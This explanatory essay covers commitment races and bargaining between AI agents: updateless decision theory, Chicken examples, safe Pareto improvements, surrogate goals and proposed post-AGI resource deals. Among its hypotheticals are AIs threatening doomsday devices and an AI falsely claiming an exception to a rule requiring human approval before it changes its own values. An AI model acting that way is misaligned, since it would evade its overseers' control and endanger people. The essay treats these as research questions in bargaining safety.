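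If an agent learns everything first and then uses what it has learned to decide which information to use, a rival can influence that decision by giving the agent something to learn. The agent can make the decision independent of what it learns only by deciding in advance, while it is still ignorant.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn as much as it likes, and admitted he had caricatured such agents as scared of information. But he maintained that the agent must still decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and so may clash.

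One reader proposed that an agent could let its own calculations change its policy but stay updateless about what it observes, so it would have no reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto objected that philosophers have long disputed whether there is a sharp line between what one can work out by reasoning and what one has to observe. He added that even if all agents drew the line in the same place, some might refuse to respect it because they hoped to exploit those that did.

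Ben's published code shows how that could happen. Suppose Alice works out from the code that Ben will drive straight. It's debatable whether this counts as a calculation or an observation, but if it counts as a calculation, she swerves. Ben could then win by making his stubbornness easy to calculate. The reader who proposed the rule was willing to accept some such losses in exchange for a much simpler theory.

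Soto also argues that greater intelligence won't make the problem go away. A clever enough AI can beat a person at Go, but beating a copy of itself never gets easier, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks reaching a good bargain is more like playing against a copy. Smarter agents find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. He doesn't claim that cooperation is impossible. Most thinking may be safe in practice, and agents may notice this before they get caught in a race.

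In Soto's view, open-minded updatelessness still faces the trade-off, and only explores which partial commitments look beneficial given what people know about game theory today. A defender of the rule replied that it can recommend that an agent stop being open-minded if the agent knows a specific reason why staying so would hurt it, such as a rival that punishes open-minded agents. The defender added that it would be arbitrary for an agent to assume such a reason exists when it knows of none.

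This reply seems right about what an agent should do given its beliefs, but it doesn't address Soto's worry, which is about agents whose beliefs differ.

### When both drivers are updateless

Alice's example has only one updateless agent. The predictor adapts to her, and she has to decide how firm to be. DiGiovanni says that if both sides are updateless and each refuses to let the other's demand influence its own, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, like the two blindfolded drivers, with no guarantee that they start with the same expectations.

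Suppose Ann and Ben each believe there is a 5% chance that the other will dare. That is low enough to make daring worthwhile, so both dare and they crash. Both knew that the other might dare and calculated correctly from their beliefs, but they gave that possibility too little weight.

Open-mindedness does little to help Ann and Ben, because it corrects an agent's list of possibilities and the principles it uses to weigh them. Ann could reflect on whether 5% was a reasonable figure, but to improve it she would naturally want to study Ben, and she has resolved not to let what she learns about his demand affect her own.

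Timing also matters, because Alice could still swerve after she saw the predictor dare. If two agents act at the same moment, each may learn what it overlooked only when they crash.

DiGiovanni therefore distinguishes two kinds of bad commitment. An agent may commit to something foolish because it overlooked a consideration that wouldn't have weakened its position, and deferring the choice helps with this. Or it may make a demand incompatible with the other side's because knowing the other side's demand would have weakened its position. Deferring reflection changes little in this second case, because the agent has chosen not to use the knowledge it most needs.

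### Would a race close an agent's mind?

An agent that starts out open-minded might decide to stop being so. Macé and colleagues think it would do this only for one or more of three reasons: staying open-minded takes more computation, it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others might respond better if the agent were closed-minded. They leave the details to later work, because answering the question requires a model of what an agent expects its future self to believe. How a race would affect each reason is therefore conjecture.

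Computation is probably the weakest of them. To reconsider its policy, an agent must work out new starting probabilities and compare policies across every kind of opponent it can imagine. That could be a lot of work, but machines can reason quickly, and the agent only has to do it when something new occurs to it. In a race, the computation would matter if the new idea came minutes before the agent had to act.

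An agent has more reason to fear changing its mind in ways it would now reject when it has rivals. Kokotajlo pointed out that rivals have a motive to supply ideas that will make the agent give way. An agent that expected a stream of alarming scenarios designed to weaken it might sensibly decide to stop considering new ones. A fast takeoff could add to the fear, because the version of the agent that reconsiders the policy next month might think very differently from the one that adopted it.

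A race seems most likely to strengthen the third reason, which concerns how others respond. Alice's example doesn't make this obvious, because she gains nothing by closing her mind if every normal predictor predicts her perfectly. An open-minded Alice dares anyway when *p* is below 10%, and she is better off swerving when it is above 10%, even though normal predictors take advantage of her.

But Macé and colleagues suggest that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice intends to dare and has already considered crazy predictors, giving them a probability of 5%. A normal predictor has to judge whether she might think of something else and change her mind. One time in ten it wrongly concludes that she will, so it dares too. Her chance of meeting an opponent that dares despite her policy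 is therefore 14.5% (5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%). That is more than 10%, so she has to swerve when dared, and gets −1.

If she makes herself closed-minded in a way that any predictor can read, normal predictors stop misjudging her and the danger falls back to 5%. Always daring is then worth −0.5, so closing her mind gains her half a point.

Racing agents have less time to study each other, so they are more likely to misjudge an opponent whose policy depends on what it may think of next. Agents that think faster also have new ideas more often, so they are harder to predict unless methods for inspecting them improve just as quickly. In both cases an agent has more to gain by becoming simple and rigid.

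By closing her mind now, Alice bets that her present list of opponents is complete. If the right figure, including opponents she has yet to imagine, is 20%, her closed-minded policy is worth −2, and staying open-minded would have got her −1. Agents that have reflected least will find this bet most attractive. Before she is dared for the first time, Alice sees no possibility of a crash, so closing her mind seems to have no downside.

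An agent could protect itself by reserving some probability for opponents it can't yet describe. In this example, Alice would keep her mind open if she thought there was more than a 10% chance of meeting an opponent that would dare regardless, whether or not she could say why. But she has no reliable way to tell how much probability to reserve, and a rival that reserves less will be ready to close its mind first.

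## What can be settled early so that the rest can wait?

An agent under pressure could limit itself to commitments that leave its main bargaining choice open. It might settle how it will negotiate, or what will happen if negotiations fail, and decide later how much to demand.

### Committing to a procedure

In the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 post, one reader proposed that an agent commit only to a procedure. When the agent meets a counterpart, the two would use what they know by then to agree on a model of the world, then apply an accepted bargaining solution to it, such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky.

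Suppose both AIs in Kokotajlo's story accept the Nash rule. In the earlier example, the second AI lost two units for each unit the first AI took beyond 5, and the rule gave them 5 and 10. If the second AI lost only one unit for each extra unit the first took, the rule would give them 7.5 each. An AI that vows to demand a fixed number of units has to know this rate in advance, but one that commits to the rule can learn it later.

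The reader accepted that agents would still have to choose which solutions count as acceptable. If one AI accepts only the Nash solution and the other only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the procedure doesn't prevent war between them. Agents also need compatible methods for agreeing on a model of the world, and an agent may not have thought of the method its counterpart uses.

AIs could also race to make threats, even if they all follow the procedure faithfully, because the Nash solution depends on what each party would get if the talks failed. Suppose two AIs are dividing 10 units and get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. If the first can bind itself to do 4 units of damage to the second whenever talks fail, without losing anything itself, the solution gives the first 7 units and the second 3.

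Kokotajlo thought the proposal might be reasonable, but he wanted it to be flexible enough for decent agents that refuse to agree on a model of the world. He also wanted stronger evidence that it was safe, since other commitments that had looked good to him turned out to be dangerous.

The reader suggested adding a "deliberation module" that generates and examines arguments. The agent would follow its procedure unless its counterpart gave reasons that convinced the module. Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided the module was neither a coward nor a bully. He wanted it to reason about universal principles and natural points of agreement, not about which choice had the best expected outcome. If it reasoned about expected outcomes, a credible threat would itself be a good reason to give in.

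Rivals would still have a motive to search for arguments that move the module in their favour. They could also deny it time to think. Another reader imagined an AI that calls off a deal if the other side spends more than ten computation cycles considering it. Under that limit, the module could use only conclusions it had already reached. Someone else replied that salespeople already do something similar when they tell customers the price will go up the next day.

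### Why a promise to back down can backfire

An agent could instead make a firm demand and promise to withdraw it if it conflicts with another agent's. Two AIs that each demanded 60% of a resource could then withdraw their demands.

Suppose one AI promises to accept whatever is left if its rival has made an incompatible demand. A rival that foresees this has no reason to demand only 60%. It can commit to demanding 95%, and the first AI will withdraw its own demand and take 5%. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI that expects to be exploited like this may prefer an unconditional demand, even if it can make a conditional one.

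The promise fails because it rewards the rival for causing the clash. The AI could withdraw only sometimes, as in Yudkowsky's policy for unfair offers, so that a greedy demand gains nothing on average. Some clashes would still end in disaster.

### Making conflict less harmful without changing the demands

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022, change what happens when parties' demands conflict without changing the demands themselves. They leave no party worse off, whatever strategies the parties started with.

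Ordinary compromises usually don't have this property. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone who can either let two people play Chicken or give each of them $5. To know which is better for them, that person would have to predict how the game would end. One can recommend an SPI without making that prediction.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The second driver has a third option, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving is always better. But 8 is the largest total the two can reach, and they can share it if the first driver pays the second.

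Before the game, the drivers agree that each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve", and that what they wrote will determine what they do. If both write "dare", they draw lots, which gives a 5/12 chance that they crash, and otherwise both swerve. In every other case, the second driver concedes and the first pays between 3 and 5.

| What the drivers choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
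|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agreement doesn't change which choice is better for a driver. In both games, a driver should dare only if the other's chance of daring is below one in six. If they play both games the same way, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree on who would have won.

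Making only the crash less harmful could leave both drivers worse off. The next table assumes they play the equilibrium in which each dares with the same probability.

| Game | Chance that each driver dares | Chance that both dare | Each driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 3% | 2.67 |
| Original, but a crash costs each driver only 2 | 40% | 16% | 2.20 |
| The agreement | 17% | 3% | 3.83 |

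A milder crash makes daring more attractive, so the drivers dare more often and lose more than the milder crash saves them. The agreement avoids this by also improving the outcomes of swerving.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states the assumption that players will treat two games with the same structure alike. But Ann might be more willing to write "dare" on a piece of paper than to drive at Ben's car. Software that reasons only from payoffs may be more consistent, though nobody has shown this for AIs in serious disputes.

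Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of SPI on random two-player games, 50,000 of each size. Allowing the players to pay each other made SPIs considerably more common and more valuable. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on one SPI, because the players could haggle over how to share the gains.

Some SPIs depend on when the players make their other commitments. In one scheme, the drivers play Chicken without the option to concede, and every outcome except a crash is worth 6 in total. They agree never to actually crash. If both choose "dare", they take a harmless outcome and pay an outsider 24, so that each still ends up with −9. If each dares one time in six, the right to this payment is worth two-thirds of a unit, and the drivers can sell it before they play and share the proceeds.

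Sauerberg and Oesterheld require that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise the drivers could raise the price by committing to drive recklessly.

### Renegotiating after the demands clash

AIs with incompatible demands could also agree on a less destructive way to fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. The device goes off because the demands add up to 130% and can't both be met.

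Suppose each AI instead submits a program with an extra clause. The program makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and the other program has a similar clause, it proposes that both sides try to take control without doomsday devices. If the proposals match, both sides carry them out. Against an AI without such a clause, each program behaves as it originally would have. In a more peaceful version, the AIs would simulate the war and honour the result.

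*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, uses the term "renegotiation" for replacing a conflict with a fallback outcome. The fallback has to be better than the conflict, but not so good that it rewards anyone for causing one.

In the example, the first AI would get 20% if it gave in completely, and the second would get 50% if it did. Suppose each AI cares only about its average share and has a 35% chance of winning everything in a fight without doomsday devices. The first AI would then do better by fighting than by giving in, so it would have a reason to hold out for more. If instead the first had a 20% chance of winning and the second a 50% chance, with neither winning the other 30% of the time, neither would gain by fighting rather than giving in. Both would still do far better than if the device went off.

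### When would each side join?

An SPI benefits everyone if they all adopt it and keep their original demands. But an AI that expects a milder conflict may demand more, much as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. The second AI might have demanded 80% only because it knew the doomsday device would probably stay switched off.

DiGiovanni and colleagues identify conditions under which each agent would still prefer to join. One is that an agent's demand doesn't depend on whether its counterpart joins, in which case joining cannot leave the counterpart worse off.

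An agent may also worry that counterparts that don't use SPIs will bargain harder against those that do. The proof assumes that agents don't expect this. The argument for this assumption is that an agent can withhold its fallback from any counterpart that bargains this way, so the counterpart would lose the benefit it was trying to exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes the objection that a rival might avoid studying the agent closely, for fear of being exploited, and set its demand knowing only that the agent uses SPIs.

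The agents might also insist on different SPIs. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution, each agent offers a set of fallbacks, none of which is better for the other agent than fully accepting the first agent's demand. Together with the other conditions, this lets them agree on an SPI that leaves neither worse off than if it had given in completely.

The result also assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests independence isn't essential, but this needs checking. Verification looks harder for current language models, because a rival can't simply read their policies.

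Some researchers think an agent's demand should meet a stricter test. It should be what the agent would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't join the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Suppose an AI demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't. It passes the first test but fails the stricter one, because the prospect of an SPI raised its demand by ten points. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether the stricter test is necessary.

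### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an AI's owner gives it to draw threats away from what the owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business whose competitor threatens to spend money on negative advertising unless the business leaves the local market. The business could make its AI agent care as much about the competitor burning that money as about the advertising. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if it carries out the threat, the business loses nothing.

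Suppose that leaving the market would cost the business $30,000 and the advertising would cost it $100,000. The agent should refuse if it thinks there is less than a 30% chance that the competitor will carry out the threat. With the surrogate goal, the agent applies the same 30% threshold to the threat to burn money. The competitor is as likely to get its way as before, so it loses nothing by switching threats. To give the competitor a reason to switch, the owner could make the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal.

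The Center on Long-Term Risk says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before any other bargaining commitments. This is because an owner who sets the bargaining policy after arranging for threats to be harmless has no reason ever to give in, and so may tell the agent to refuse every time. The competitor would foresee this and go back to threatening the advertising. If the agent adopts the surrogate goal first and then sets its own policy, it cares about the burned money and has no such reason to be reckless.

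An agent that defers everything until it is wiser may wait too long. Oesterheld has warned that even a plan to use surrogate goals in twenty years could cause trouble if someone made many decisions differently in the meantime because they expected those goals to protect them. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, so an agent that hurriedly adopted that theory, or its open-minded version, might already have made its commitments in the wrong order.

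Current language models can imitate a surrogate goal, at least in written scenarios. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues built 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether models responded to both the same way. A simple instruction to adopt the goal worked much less well than fine-tuning (further training on examples) or a three-step procedure.

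In that procedure, the model first checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat, using a separate prompt. The model then responds to the rewritten version under a third prompt, which need not mention surrogate goals. This keeps the model from refusing on the grounds that the real threat is harmless. The procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

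All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. Credibility is a larger problem. A competitor will switch threats only if it trusts the agent to treat both threats alike, which requires trusting that the first two steps really run and that the owner won't remove them after the switch.

### How early choices could close off these options

In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default, though this isn't overwhelmingly likely. It wants to keep early AIs and their developers from accidentally making SPIs impossible, either by removing other parties' reasons to join or by leaving later AIs unable to take part.

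In one of the agenda's examples, developers adopt a sensible safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the AI could never adopt one. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult people, and describes the added risk as minimal. Developers might still hesitate, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons would have a motive to claim that the exception applied.

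The group plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that could rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for such commitments. Other tests would check whether models understand what SPIs are, suggest one when it is clearly advisable, and look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision if they have time. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents.

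Training models to do better on these tests could backfire by making them delay commitments that would have supported SPIs. The group therefore wants to focus on clear errors. It expects these to appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and isn't sure how much it can learn from them about future AIs.

This work has produced little evidence so far. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the group has posted a brief report on its first tests and is building a benchmark of how well models understand SPIs, but that its very small staff is slowing progress. The update gives no failure rates. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out a workflow and his rough idea of what counts as unambiguously bad. In April, the group had the impression that models mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot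 of background. An AI that had to choose its bargaining commitments soon might therefore overlook SPIs or misunderstand them.

### Agreements that depend on not knowing who will win

Some agreements become harder to make as the parties learn more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes the house.

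Its main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources. Without a deal, one will gain so large a lead that it ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Each values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each side values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. Together they would need 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to share.

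| Chance that the United States would win | Surplus from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

The expected surplus shrinks with time even if one side is already ahead. If that side's odds are 80%, the surplus is 84% of the total. Suppose that in the next year the odds will move to either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. The surplus would then be 96% or 37%, an average of 66%. The leading side may want to wait for more bargaining power, but Forethought argues that the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now, and that both would still gain.

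The countries need to be uncertain about who will win, not about what is fair or what they value, so this doesn't necessarily reverse the usual advice to reflect before committing. More reflection on fairness and values wouldn't reduce the surplus if the odds of winning stayed the same, but those odds will probably change while the countries reflect.

The size of the surplus depends heavily on how Forethought's model assumes the countries value resources. An AI that valued each extra unit equally would see an even chance of 10,000 units as worth about 5,000. Two such AIs would gain nothing by splitting the total, unless they also wanted to avoid the damage from competing for it. The model also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each was 95% sure of winning, each would demand at least 63% of the resources, so no deal could satisfy both.

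Enforcement is another obstacle, because a side that becomes confident of winning has a reason to break the deal. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so that neither gains a decisive lead, or build AI systems that punish violations even when their owners would rather not. It leans towards thinking that some mix of methods would work, though they would be largely untested. Automated punishment would also share the danger that makes commitment races frightening, because a system that nobody can call off might mistake an innocent act for a violation.

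Forethought worries most that people would sign such deals before they were wise enough. It cites the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People or AIs that sold claims to distant resources might make the same mistake and have no way to earn the resources back.

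The essay proposes several safeguards. Parties could agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model judged it unwise given what they could have known when they signed. Society could limit how much anyone may give away early, perhaps to 10% of their eventual share. A deal could also settle who owns resources but not how to use them, leaving more of the difficult moral questions for later.

Forethought favours allowing some early deals with such protections. It considers power-sharing between countries the most promising kind and also the hardest to achieve.

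The parties could also limit a deal to resources they expect to use within about 20 years, and negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. A temporary deal leaves time to reflect, but if one side has become much stronger by the time it ends, the new terms will favour that side. Knowing this, both sides might race to become stronger before the deal expires, and it could collapse early.
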